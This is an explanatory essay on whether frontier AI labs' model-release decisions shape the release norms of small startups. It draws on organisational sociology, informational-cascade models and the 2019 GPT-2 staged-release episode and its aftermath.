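# Do the release decisions of frontier AI labs set the norms that small startups follow?

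## What is a release norm, and which startups could one reach?

A developer releases an AI model when it lets people outside the company use it. The developer can offer the model to everyone, to a chosen few or to nobody, and can either keep it on its own computers or publish the files so that others can run it on theirs. Nobody has settled which option is right for which model. Solaiman (2023) noted in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that the field had no standards body to define a responsible release, and that the organisations building the systems largely decided for themselves.

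Release decisions by frontier labs attract the most attention. These labs are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models are among the most capable of their time. Startups (young, privately funded companies with few staff) also make release decisions, and they can see what the labs do. Whether they follow the labs is hard to establish, because a startup may make the same decision as a lab for unrelated reasons. Telling these cases apart requires some definitions, starting with the release options.

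### From unreleased models to open weights

Training produces a set of weights, the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run and alter the model. A developer can release the weights, or keep them and sell use of the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's machines. Solaiman placed these options on a gradient of six levels, based on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022.

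| Level | What outsiders get | Early example | What the developer can correct later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or a paper and selected samples | DeepMind's Gopher | Everything |
| Staged release | A weaker version first, or a smaller audience | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Whatever it has not yet released |
| Hosted access | A web page or chat window | Midjourney | The model, its filters, each user's account |
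| API access | A connection for their own software | OpenAI's GPT-3 | The same, plus limits on volume |
| Downloadable | The weights | Meta's OPT-175B | Future versions only |
| Fully open | Weights, code, training data and documentation | BigScience's BLOOM | Future versions only |

The last two rows both count as open weights. People often call such models open source, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this a misnomer for most of them because their developers withhold the training code and data. Under gated access, the developer decides who can use the model, by waitlist, application or account, and can withdraw permission. Gated access is usually provided through hosting or an API.

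Staged release fits the list a little awkwardly because it is a schedule, while the other five levels are forms of access. OpenAI staged GPT-2 by publishing the weights of successively larger versions, none of which it could take back once published. A lab can also keep the weights private and give more people access to the model in stages. Anthropic did this in 2026 with its Mythos models, whose hacking ability had alarmed the company. In under three months, it went from giving a handful of organisations access to selling Fable 5, a public version with added safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

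The difference between the levels matters most when something goes wrong. A developer that hosts its model can watch how people use it, block an account, strengthen a safeguard or switch the model off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) counts all these powers as lost for any downloaded copy of the weights. That same June, Anthropic took Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, offline days after launching them, to comply with a US government directive against their use by foreign nationals, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Anthropic later posted a notice that the models were available again. If the company had published the weights, it could have done little more than take down its own copy of the files.

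Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, say that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back. It can publish a corrected version, but the correction reaches only those who choose to install it. The point is somewhat more credible coming from them because the Chinese company Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, publishes open models itself. Restrictions on hosted models can also fail. Solaiman pointed out that people with access can share their passwords or screens with people who don't have it.

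A small firm may be unable to use a model even after it is released. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) centres on the difference between release, which determines whether a model is available, and access, which depends on whether a given person has the hardware, skill and documentation to use it. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, needed at least eight Nvidia H100 chips in early 2025, even at reduced numerical precision. At roughly $25,000 a chip, that is about $200,000 before servers and electricity. A startup without that sum can rent the same model from a hosting company, but the host can monitor, limit or cut off the startup's use much as a closed lab could.

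### Five parts of a release practice

A firm's release practice is what it does when it makes a model or product available. It has five parts: who gets access, what the firm tests, what it documents, which uses it forbids and what it monitors afterwards. Some cost much more than others.

The least restricted access is the cheapest for a developer to provide. When a developer publishes a model's weights, whoever downloads them pays the running costs, whereas restricting access requires servers, accounts and someone to check applicants. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends verified access for some powerful open-weight models, but warns that this requires continuing investment, monitoring and infrastructure.

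Testing costs much less when the test already exists. Running *Risky-Bench* (2026), a ready-made safety test for AI agents, costs an estimated $50 to $500 per model in API fees, based on the paper's figures. Capability tests cost somewhat more. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median of roughly $800 to run one agent through eight of them, and *EarlyEval* (2026) reports more than $2,200 to run one software test once with an expensive model. A team that tests after every change pays these costs dozens of times. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that total benchmarking costs have been rising even as the price of a given level of performance falls, because newer models are larger and reason at greater length.

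Writing a new test can be much more expensive than running an existing one. OpenAI's GDPval is a set of job tasks that working professionals wrote and reviewed. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) roughly estimates, from typical wages, that it cost at least $500,000 to produce. The paper puts the cost of a machine-written substitute at under $1,000, with the caveat that GDPval's data may well be better. So a funded startup can probably afford to run somebody else's safety test, but it may not be able to afford one that fits its own product, or a person who knows how to interpret the result.

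Documentation takes more time than money. It is usually a model card, a document published with a model that states what it is for, how it was tested and where it fails. Solaiman found such documents in many companies' releases, although nothing required them. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of 161 papers, describes the work as labour-intensive and hard to keep up when models change quickly.

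Use restrictions are easier to write than to enforce. A behavioural-use licence forbids listed uses of a model and usually requires anyone who redistributes the model to impose the same limits. The owner has to find and pursue breaches. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but people allegedly used its models for military purposes anyway. *Beyond the Binary* concludes from this case that legal terms give little practical security once weights are public.

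Monitoring is the only part that continues indefinitely, and it requires a hosted product, usage records, filters and staff who act on what they find. Solaiman and colleagues add that filters drive customers away when they block harmless requests.

Large companies can give some of this work to dedicated teams. The review of 161 papers found that the pressure to survive often leaves startups little room for it. Model cards and licences are public and easy to copy. Testing and monitoring take more resources and happen mostly out of public view, so an outsider who counts model cards may conclude that a practice is spreading when only its paperwork is.

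### Norms, habits, contracts and laws

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* defines norms roughly as a group's rules about what its members may, must or must not do, kept in place by social sanctions. A release norm is a shared expectation among developers about which release practices are acceptable. It can be restrictive, calling for caution before or after release, or permissive, making fast or open release acceptable. Permissive norms are easy to overlook because a firm that follows one may seem to be just doing what it likes.

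In *Diagnosing Norms*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri makes finer distinctions between customs, descriptive norms and social norms. People follow a custom because it meets their needs, regardless of what others do, as when they put up umbrellas in the rain. They follow a descriptive norm on condition that they believe most people in their reference network, meaning the people who matter to them for that decision, follow it. For a social norm, they must also believe that those people think one ought to comply.

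A startup might launch its product through a waitlist for several reasons. If it has rented too few chips to serve many users at once, the waitlist is a custom, and the startup would have one even if every lab gave everyone immediate access. If it uses a waitlist because respected developers launch that way, it is following a descriptive norm. If it also expects those developers to think less of it for skipping the waitlist, the norm is a social one. The waitlist looks the same in each case. The respected developers may be other startups with the same investor rather than OpenAI or Anthropic, in which case a lab's decision might have little effect.

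Unlike a norm, a supplier's usage policy is a contract that a startup must follow once it has accepted it, whether or not anyone thinks the policy sensible. A startup that breaks it can lose its account or be sued. A law binds even firms that never agreed to it, and the state enforces it. These categories can overlap, since a lab can write a norm into its terms and a legislature can later enact it. But startups behave differently depending on why they comply. If a startup changes supplier and drops a safeguard the next day, it probably kept the safeguard because the contract required it.

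When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it gave the model to about 20 customers first, which resembled a staged release. ABC News reported that OpenAI did this at the request of the Trump administration, and the company said it did not want government vetting to become the long-term default. The executive order behind the vetting scheme described participation as voluntary, so the limited launch was not plainly a legal requirement, and OpenAI also cited its own uncertainty about the risks. A startup that took the launch as a sign of how careful developers behave could still have copied it. That would be norm contagion, the spread of a release practice because other firms' conduct changed what a firm regards as acceptable, even though OpenAI had acted partly under pressure.

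### Three kinds of startup

How much of a frontier lab's release practice a startup can copy depends on how many release decisions the startup makes itself. Suppose a company of thirty people trains its own language model for Portuguese legal documents. It can decide all five parts of release practice: whether to keep the weights private, sell access through an API or publish everything, and which tests, documents, forbidden uses and monitoring to adopt. The firms that rent it chips may impose conditions, but no other developer has made the release decision for it.

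A second invented company, with eight staff, downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it (trains it a little further) on veterinary records. The original developer has already made the weights public and decided what the model was trained on, which requests it refuses and what the licence forbids. The company still decides whether to host its version or publish it, who may use it, and what to test, document and monitor. It has good reason to test, because the original developer's test results may no longer hold for the altered model. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data weakened a model's safeguards.

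In the third company, four people sell a homework helper that runs on a frontier lab's API. They have no weights to publish or withhold, and the lab decides which of its models they can buy. In September 2026, Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available, at $10 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $50 per million output tokens, and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The lab also sets the usage policy, trains the model to refuse some requests, watches for abuse and can withdraw the model, as Anthropic did in June. The four people still decide which pupils may sign up, whether to try the helper on children's questions before launch, what to tell parents about its mistakes, which topics it turns away and who reads the complaints.

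A norm can affect only the choices a startup still has. It could reach every part of the legal company's practice and a good part of the veterinary company's. Much of what looks like the homework company imitating a lab will result from the lab's contract and software. For example, if the homework helper declines to explain how to make a weapon because the underlying model declines, the company hasn't adopted a norm.

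The test for any one startup is whether a lab's decision changed what the startup treated as acceptable, or whether the startup would have done the same anyway. Bicchieri's preferred check is an experiment in which researchers tell one group how other people behaved, tell a second group nothing, and compare what the two groups do. That is hard to arrange with working companies. Researchers can instead ask founders what they would do if most of their reference network behaved differently, but Bicchieri regards this as less precise, and founders may misremember their reasons or make them sound better. Dated records help where a lab changed its policy while a startup's costs, contracts and legal duties stayed the same. It is evidence of contagion if the startup then changed course and gave the lab's decision as its reason, and evidence against if the startup had already settled on its course.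 The answer may also vary from firm to firm, since the same practice can be a custom for some members of a group and a norm for others at the same time, as a reviewer of Bicchieri's book observed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

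## How could a large lab's decision change what a startup does?

Suppose a frontier lab announces that it will keep its next model's weights private because testers found it was good at forging contracts. The thirty-person company with the Portuguese legal model, which had planned to publish its own weights that month, now hesitates. It may believe that the lab has found a real danger, or only that publishing would now look reckless to investors. It could also decide that the lab has left a gap in the market, and publish sooner. Sociologists and economists described reactions like these decades before anyone released a language model. Only some of them would count as norm contagion.

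### Pressure to conform

The sociologists DiMaggio and Powell observed in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983, reprinted in 2000) that once organisations form a recognisable field, the people who run them keep trying to change them, for sensible reasons, and paradoxically make them more alike. They attribute this to three pressures: coercive pressure, which comes from political influence and the need for legitimacy; mimetic pressure, which comes from uncertainty; and normative pressure, which comes from the professions.

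The legal company could face all three pressures. The pressure is coercive if a justice ministry will buy only from developers with controls like the lab's. It is mimetic if the company cannot tell how risky its own model is and copies a lab that seems to know. It is normative if the company's engineers studied with the lab's engineers, attend the same conferences, and have come to share their view that publishing untested weights is bad practice. The term "normative" is a little misleading here, since a release norm can also spread through imitation. Coercion differs from the other two because a company that adds controls to win the ministry's contract has not changed its mind about what is acceptable, although its staff may come to think of the controls as normal after a few years.

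Startups won't necessarily end up resembling labs. Beckert (2010) argues that the same three pressures can also make organisations less alike, and that it is hard to say when they will have which effect. Engineers with a background in open-source software may face professional pressure to publish, while colleagues from a safety team face pressure to withhold. A lab's closed release can also make an open one more attractive to a startup, which then reacts to the lab without adopting its norm. This may have happened with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022.

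### Dependence on whoever holds the resources

*The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978) explains conformity as a result of power. An organisation needs money, supplies and information from others, who can make demands in return. *Resource Dependence Theory* (Davis and Cobb, 2009) traces the idea to the sociologist Richard Emerson, who held that A has power over B to the extent that A controls something B values and cannot get elsewhere. The four people with the homework helper depend heavily on the lab whose API they use if no other model can explain fractions as well, but the lab has little power over them if three competitors sell an equally good model and switching takes an afternoon.

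How much a company pays a supplier is a poor guide to this kind of power. Nienhüser (2008) explains in *Resource Dependence Theory* that a resource is critical if the organisation could not function without it, even if it is a small part of total costs. The homework company, for example, could not sell anything without card payments, even though they may cost it only 3% of its sales.

Dependence can also be mutual. Davis and Cobb give the example of General Motors, which needed car bodies from Fisher Body, while Fisher Body needed General Motors to buy most of what it made. A startup that buys a large share of a lab's API output could similarly press the lab to loosen a filter or release a model sooner. This is possible under the theory, but few startups are important enough to a lab to try it.

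Pfeffer and Salancik's theory differs sharply from DiMaggio and Powell's on legitimacy. Wry, Cobb and Aldrich (2013) point out in *More than a Metaphor* that Pfeffer and Salancik thought approval mattered mainly when whoever gives it also controls information or material resources. If so, a startup that buys nothing from Anthropic can largely ignore what Anthropic's researchers think of its launch, but it has to listen to its lead investor. The lab might still influence the startup indirectly if the investor sees the lab as a model of good conduct.

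Wry and colleagues think later researchers neglected the theory's most distinctive point, that an organisation's environment is made up of other organisations that want different things. For example, a hospital may want six weeks of test results from a startup whose investor wants a launch in June. The startup cannot satisfy both, and satisfying either one will limit what it can do next. A large lab's decision could then help the hospital or the investor make its case, even if the decision did not cause their disagreement.

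Nienhüser notes that giving in to one demand makes an organisation more likely to face others, because people take the first success as a sign that pressure works. Nienhüser judges the theory well confirmed overall, but finds that it lists possible reactions without systematically explaining when an organisation will comply with a demand and when it will try to avoid it.

### From compliance to resistance

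Christine Oliver offered an answer to that question in 1991 by combining the two theories. In *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, Winecoff and Watkins (2022) summarise the five responses in Oliver's framework and use it to interpret interviews with AI founders. The invented examples below show what the legal company might do if its customers came to expect a safety test before every release.

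| Response | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Acquiescence | Tests each model and publishes the results |
| Compromise | Tests for the two risks its biggest customers ask about |
| Avoidance | Publishes a testing policy but rarely runs the tests |
| Defiance | Announces that it will not test, and explains why |
| Manipulation | Joins the committee that writes the test and argues for an easier one |

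This kind of avoidance is called decoupling, which means that an organization adopts a policy in public without changing what it does in practice. From outside, it can look the same as acquiescence.

Oliver argues that organisations comply more readily when they expect to benefit, and resist more when the people they answer to disagree or when the demand conflicts with their own goals. They are also more likely to resist legal coercion than a diffuse norm they can adopt voluntarily. Founders may therefore copy a practice from a lab they admire that they would resist if a regulator required it, but they can also ignore a voluntary norm if they find it too burdensome.

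### Copying as a way of learning

Imitation can also be a reasonable way to learn. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who choose in turn between two options. Each person has some private evidence and sees earlier choices, but not the evidence behind them. An informational cascade begins when a person's best option is to copy the earlier choices, whatever their own evidence suggests.

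Suppose startups decide one after another whether to publish their weights or keep them private. One option is right for all of them, and at the outset both are equally likely to be right. Each firm runs its own tests, which point to the right option with probability 0.7. A firm whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

The first firm has only its own tests to go on, so it chooses correctly with probability 0.7. The second firm can infer from that choice what the first firm's tests showed. If its own tests agree, it does the same. If they disagree, the two results cancel out and it tosses the coin. That gives three possible outcomes:

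- Both firms choose correctly: 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595
- Both firms choose wrongly: 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195
- The firms choose differently: 1 − 0.595 − 0.195 = 0.21

If the first two firms make the same choice, a cascade has begun. Suppose both published. The probability of that is 0.595 if publishing is right and 0.195 if it is wrong, so the odds are about 3 to 1 that it is right. If a third firm's own tests point the other way, they give odds of 7 to 3 against publishing. Combining the two leaves odds of about 1.3 to 1 in favour, or 57%, so the third firm publishes despite its tests. The fourth firm knows that the third would have published whatever its tests showed, so it learns nothing from that choice and faces the same calculation, as does every later firm.

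If the first two firms disagree, their choices cancel out and the third firm is in the same position as the first. Each new pair has a 21% chance of disagreeing, so the chance that no cascade has begun after ten firms is 0.21⁵, or about 0.04%. A cascade will almost certainly begin eventually, and the chance that it favors the wrong choice is 0.195 ÷ (0.595 + 0.195), or about 25%.

A firm that ignored everyone else would be wrong 30% of the time, so copying reduces errors only slightly. A thousand startups that made the same choice would provide no more evidence than the two that began the cascade. If eleven firms instead published their test results and followed the majority, they would be wrong about 8% of the time. A lab that publishes its test results along with its decision therefore gives startups a way to judge the decision.

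A famous lab can make a cascade start sooner. Suppose the lab moves first and every startup believes its evidence is right 90% of the time. A startup whose own tests disagree still puts the chance that the lab is right at 79%, so it copies the lab, and the cascade begins with the second firm instead of the third or later. The chance of a wrong cascade is then the chance that the lab is wrong. If the lab is right 90% of the time, that chance is 10%, and the startups do well to follow. If the lab is right only 70% of the time despite its reputation, they all choose wrongly 30% of the time, more often than if no firm had stood out. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that even a slight advantage has this effect. Every startup would follow a lab with 71% accuracy, which would mislead them 29% of the time. With these numbers, a leader improves the startups' choices only if its accuracy is above about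 75%.

The model fits some release decisions better than others. It assumes that the same option is right for everyone, but a lab may have good reason to withhold an AI model that can attack banks, while a startup may have no reason to withhold one that sorts invoices. Followers must also be able to see what others did, which is easy with published weights and hard with private testing. Finally, the choice must be between a few distinct options. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a result by Lee that, when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, behaviour generally converges on the right one, because small differences in what people do reveal more of what each person knew. The model therefore fits the decision whether to publish weights, which is close to yes-or-no, better than the decision how many weeks to spend on testing.

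Cascades are also fragile. In the example, if somebody publishes a report that contradicts the common choice and is right only 60% of the time, a startup whose own tests also contradict that choice has a 53% chance of being right if it breaks away. It therefore does so, however many firms went along before. Bikhchandani and colleagues offer a possible real case from a New Mexico village, where the share of growers who planted a new hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949 after the villagers decided that it tasted worse. The case is only suggestive, because growers could have dropped the corn for its taste without any cascade. A later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), also associates cascades with poor use of information, inaccurate decisions and fragile mass behaviour, based on theoretical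 models.

This fragility helps identify a cascade. The 1992 paper contrasts cascades with conformity that grows firmer as more people join because it rests on punishment, a taste for fitting in, or the practical benefits of doing what others do. If startups abandon a practice after one modest piece of news, they were probably copying because they lacked information. Even then, the cascade would be norm contagion only if the belief that spread was about what a responsible developer may do. If the startups had only inferred that waitlists attract publicity, the practice would have spread without a norm.

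### A rival's launch

A lab can also change a startup's behaviour without changing anyone's beliefs. Hirshleifer and Teoh (2001), in *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets*, distinguish social learning from cases in which one party's action changes what another gains by acting. Ordinary competition is an example of the latter.

Suppose the legal company is considering three more weeks of testing, which it expects to prevent $60,000 worth of errors and refunds. Waiting would cost it $10,000 a week in lost sales, or $30,000 in total, so it waits. Then a lab launches a model that also reads Portuguese contracts. Law firms begin signing annual subscriptions, and each week of delay now costs the company $25,000. Three weeks would cost $75,000, more than the testing is expected to save, so the company launches immediately. Its founder may still think a careful company would test for three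 weeks, and may resent not doing so.

A rival's launch can weaken the case for caution in another way. If a capable model is already available to anyone who wants to misuse it, withholding a similar one prevents less harm. This reasoning can be correct or an excuse, and outsiders will often struggle to tell which. Both kinds of pressure can also affect a large lab when a startup launches first.

### What a safeguard costs a small firm

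These mechanisms can be put into a single inequality. A firm that acts in its own interest adopts a safeguard when

S + L + A > F + R

Here S is the extra profit from customers who want the safeguard. L is the value of the legitimacy the safeguard brings, for instance in raising money or hiring. A is the liability the firm expects to avoid. F is the fixed cost, which is the same for a firm of any size. R is the cost that grows with use, plus any sales lost through delay.

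A lab's decision can change each term. L rises if investors start to expect startups to do what the lab does. If the decision persuades a founder that a danger is real, the founder's estimate of A rises. A lab that gives away its testing software lowers F, and a lab that launches early raises R. A supplier's contract adds to the cost of going without the safeguard, because the startup would also lose its account. Contagion works through what people think is acceptable, so it mainly affects L. It also affects A when the founder has inferred the danger from the lab's conduct.

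Firm size matters because of the fixed cost. Take a safeguard whose only cost is one specialist at $150,000 a year. Suppose that its benefits are worth 2% of revenue and that a firm earns $200,000 per employee. A ten-person firm has revenue of $2 million and would gain $40,000 from the safeguard, which is less than the specialist's salary, so it would not adopt it. A thousand-person firm would gain $4 million. It might need several specialists, but not 100 times as many as the ten-person firm. With one specialist, the benefit equals the cost at revenue of $7.5 million, or about 38 employees.

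In practice, benefits will not track revenue this closely. A startup may win its first hospital contract only because it has the safeguard, and Winecoff and Watkins note that new firms are more likely to survive if they gain legitimacy with funders and regulators. An unknown company may therefore gain more from looking careful than an established one does. Avoiding liability, however, tends to be worth less to a startup. A company with $500,000 in the bank cannot pay damages of $10 million, and its owners normally lose no more than the company has, so the threat of a very large judgment adds little to A.

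Permissive norms may spread more easily than strict ones because they save money. The ten-person firm would hire the specialist only if a lab's example added $110,000 a year to the benefits. A permissive example doesn't have to add any benefit to make omitting the safeguard worthwhile financially. If a respected lab ships a similar model without the safeguard, a founder who felt uneasy about omitting it has one less reason to worry and keeps the $150,000.

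The argument is strongest for testing, documentation and monitoring, where the more cautious choice nearly always costs more. It is weaker for access, where the more cautious choice can bring in more money. A company that paid to train a model can lose revenue by publishing the weights, because customers no longer have to buy access from it. If it offers the model only through an API, it can charge for use. A startup that copies a lab's restricted access may therefore be copying the lab's caution, its business model, or both.

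### Telling contagion from a common cause

The mechanisms predict different things about when a startup changes, what reason its founder gives, which startups change most, and what happens after controlling for competition.

| Cause | When the startup changes | Reason it gives | Where the effect is strongest | With competition held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm contagion | After the lab's decision | What the lab did | Firms with close ties to the lab | The effect remains |
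| A supplier's contract | When the terms take effect | The terms | That supplier's customers | It remains until the firm switches |
| A shared outside pressure | When the pressure arrives | A law, a scandal or customers' demands | Firms most exposed to the pressure | It remains |
| Competition | When a rival launches or is about to | Losing customers | Direct rivals | It disappears |

Timing can rule out a lab's influence on startups more easily than it can establish it. If several startups moved before the lab did, any influence may have run from them to the lab. If the lab moved first, they may all have been responding to the same event. A scandal can affect the lab and the startups on the same day, for example, and the lab may respond first because it has more lawyers. The most useful lab decisions to study are those with a cause specific to the lab, such as a board dispute, since startups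 would have had no reason of their own to change at that moment.

The reasons founders give help distinguish cases with the same timing, but they can understate or overstate a lab's influence. Winecoff and Watkins describe institutional theory as concerned with unconscious social and cultural expectations, so a founder may follow a lab without knowing it. Another founder may cite a lab to deflect blame for a decision based on cost. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention research by Scharfstein and Stein on managers who imitate an earlier manager to protect their own reputations, and a founder with the same motive would have a strong reason to describe the imitation as prudence.

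If a norm spreads through contact, startups with closer ties to the lab, such as those that employ its former staff or share its investors, should change more. Being the lab's customer is a less useful tie to study because it comes with a contract. The comparison has to be between individual firms. Davis and Cobb criticise the original evidence for resource dependence because it came from whole industries, and a pattern among groups need not hold for their members. In the 2008 US presidential election, well over 90% of African-American voters supported Barack Obama, yet states with larger African-American populations were, if anything, slightly less likely to vote for him. Similarly, model cards could become common in the sectors where labs are most active even if no startup there had followed a lab.

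Competition is the hardest factor to hold constant, because a lab's former employees often start companies that compete with it. Researchers can compare startups that face the same rivals, or look at markets where the lab sells nothing. For example, if a lab stops publishing weights and a startup that makes models for veterinary clinics does the same, the startup probably isn't acting out of fear of losing customers to the lab.

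The tests work best together. A hypothetical example has a hundred startups that train similar models for the same market, half of them founded by former employees of one lab. In each half, 20% gate their models. The lab then stops publishing weights, and six months later 50% of the former employees' companies gate their models, compared with 30% of the others. Something that affected everyone may account for the ten-point rise in the second group. The additional 20-point rise in the first group suggests that the tie to the lab had an effect, provided that no law, contract or scandal affected those companies more than the rest. Records of the founders discussing the lab's decision at the time would make the case much stronger.

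The same design would be less useful for detecting the spread of a permissive norm. A startup short of money might skip a safeguard with or without a lab's example, so skipping it after a lab does is weak evidence of the lab's influence. Better evidence would come from a startup that already had the safeguard, could still afford it, and dropped it after a lab did.

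## Did startups that train language models follow the large labs?

In 2019 OpenAI tried to change what other developers considered acceptable. On 14 February it announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually coherent paragraphs, but published only a small version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited concerns about malicious use and called the decision an experiment in responsible disclosure. Toby Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, reports a longer-term reason that an OpenAI employee later gave him. The employee thought norms had to start changing while the idea still seemed like a joke, or developers would not be ready when it mattered. The employee had also seen Google promote similar research and wanted OpenAI to frame the discussion first.

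Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, wrote a day after OpenAI announced GPT-2 that researchers were usually very open about sharing trained models. Academics who worked on language had mostly reacted badly to the announcement, and some accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. A developer that followed OpenAI in withholding a model therefore risked some ridicule.

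### Who held back after GPT-2

Over the next nine months, several groups trained models like GPT-2 and had to decide what to do with them. The table gives each model's size as its parameter count, which is roughly the number of weights.

| Month in 2019 | Developer | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI | Published 124 million parameters |
| May | OpenAI | Published 355 million |
| May | Hugging Face, a startup | Released a chatbot demo but withheld its large model |
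| May | University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI | Published small versions of their model, Grover |
| June | Connor Leahy, an undergraduate | Announced that he would publish a copy of GPT-2, then decided not to |
| August | OpenAI | Published 774 million |
| August | AI21 Labs, a startup | Published only a 345-million version of its model |
| August | Two students at Brown University | Published a copy with 1.5 billion |
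| September | Salesforce | Published a model with 1.6 billion |
| September | The Grover team | Published its largest version |
| November | OpenAI | Published the full GPT-2, with 1.5 billion |

Hugging Face and AI21 were the only startups, and both held back. Hugging Face wrote that it was aligning itself with OpenAI and would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. One of its staff told Shevlane that publishing would have been unfair to OpenAI because Hugging Face had borrowed so much from its work, and that they expected OpenAI to release its own model soon anyway. Shevlane thinks the company probably also wanted to avoid controversy.

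AI21's decision is better evidence, because the company disagreed with OpenAI about the danger. It wrote that people were overemphasising the risk of fake news and that suppressing the technology might not be feasible. It still kept to model sizes that others had made public, out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the issue, and said it was following their lead "for now".

These two decisions fit norm contagion well. Both companies acted after OpenAI and gave its decision as their reason. Neither was protecting its sales against OpenAI, because OpenAI did not yet sell access to its language models. AI21 rejected the general alarm about fake news, which might otherwise have explained why everyone acted at once. AI21 also had not inferred from OpenAI's caution that the danger was real, as a firm in an informational cascade would. Hugging Face explicitly made its restraint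 conditional on OpenAI's, and Bicchieri distinguishes norms from customs by this kind of condition.

Their restraint also required little sacrifice. Hugging Face sold a chatbot and could run one without publishing the model behind it, and it expected to wait only a few months. The two cases show that a lab could persuade a startup to delay a release, but not that it could persuade one to give up a product.

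An argument about norms persuaded Leahy to withhold his model after a warning about its dangers had failed to. He suspected OpenAI of hoarding its own model out of greed, and he announced that he would publish his copy unless somebody changed his mind. Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy team, called him and described how propagandists might use the model. Leahy took the point but still leaned towards publishing. He then spoke to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to build superintelligent AI safely. The researcher told him that publishing would probably do little direct harm. The researcher was more concerned that labs would one day need time to make far more powerful systems safe, and thought other developers could start establishing now that they would allow labs that time. Leahy changed his mind immediately, because he didn't want to become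 famous as the first person to break the norm.

In a later *Addendum*, Leahy reported that his copy was much worse than GPT-2, so he had given up less than he thought by withholding it. On a test of predicting Wikipedia text, where lower scores are better, GPT-2 scored 18.67 and the copy 43.79. On another test the scores were 8.63 and 109.47. He doubted that the copy was even as dangerous as the smallest version OpenAI had published, although he thought someone might use it as a shortcut to a better model. It had also taken personal calls from two organisations to persuade him to withhold it, which would be hard to repeat for every student or startup with a model.

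In August OpenAI reported that Hugging Face and the Grover team had explicitly adopted similar staged releases. But Grover's lead author, Rowan Zellers, told Shevlane that he held the largest version back from the public because releasing it might "rub people the wrong way". His team had trained Grover to write fake news so that they could train detectors, and he thought the greatest danger lay in keeping such models from researchers. His decision is still evidence of a norm, since expected disapproval changed the behaviour of someone who disagreed with the policy. The restraint was weak, however, because the team published its training code and Zellers vetted people who asked for the largest model by looking up their names on Google.

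The Brown students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, thought the norm was pointless. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on GPT-2 being hard to copy. Since two master's students with no experience in language modelling had reproduced many of its results with about $50,000 worth of computing, they reasoned that many other people could too. They added that large models were the best available tool for countering machine-written text. They had emailed GPT-2's creators with technical questions and received no answer.

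These cases don't establish that contact with OpenAI determined whether developers published. Leahy held back after a call with OpenAI, while the students published after getting no reply, and Salesforce published without consulting OpenAI's policy team. But the Grover team held back its largest model in May without having contacted OpenAI, and developers who already meant to publish had little reason to ask for OpenAI's opinion.

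A supplier can make a release norm easier to break by pursuing its own sales, as Google did when its cloud division gave free computing time to both Leahy and the Brown students. Gokaslan told Shevlane that the division wanted papers showing what its chips could do. The division also asked the students to publish quietly.

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. A malicious user would have had to wait about four to seven months to download something like the full GPT-2. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's own report on the episode, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) list several groups that took a similarly cautious approach, but admit that OpenAI was largely unable to find out how far other replications had got. They recommended that labs talk to one another before publishing, because the effect of one lab's decision often depends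 on what the others do.

The developers who published may also have influenced OpenAI. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it had kept to its original plan despite the release of larger models, so that the field would have a complete test of staged release. An employee admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision.

### GPT-3 and the case for publishing

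In 2020, OpenAI offered access to its next model, GPT-3, through an API but did not release the weights. That July, a year after withholding his copy of GPT-2, Leahy founded EleutherAI with Sid Black and Leo Gao. EleutherAI says it began as a chat server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. One of its leaders, Stella Biderman, later told the US Senate that the founders believed withholding GPT-3 was stifling innovation and research into the technology's limitations and biases. The group published GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B in early 2022.

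EleutherAI is a non-profit, so it had no customers to lose to OpenAI. It acted after OpenAI's decision and gave that decision as its reason. Judged by timing, stated reason and competition, OpenAI's influence on EleutherAI is about as clear as its influence on Hugging Face, but it led to the opposite behaviour. Counting only the startups that copied labs would miss this kind of influence.

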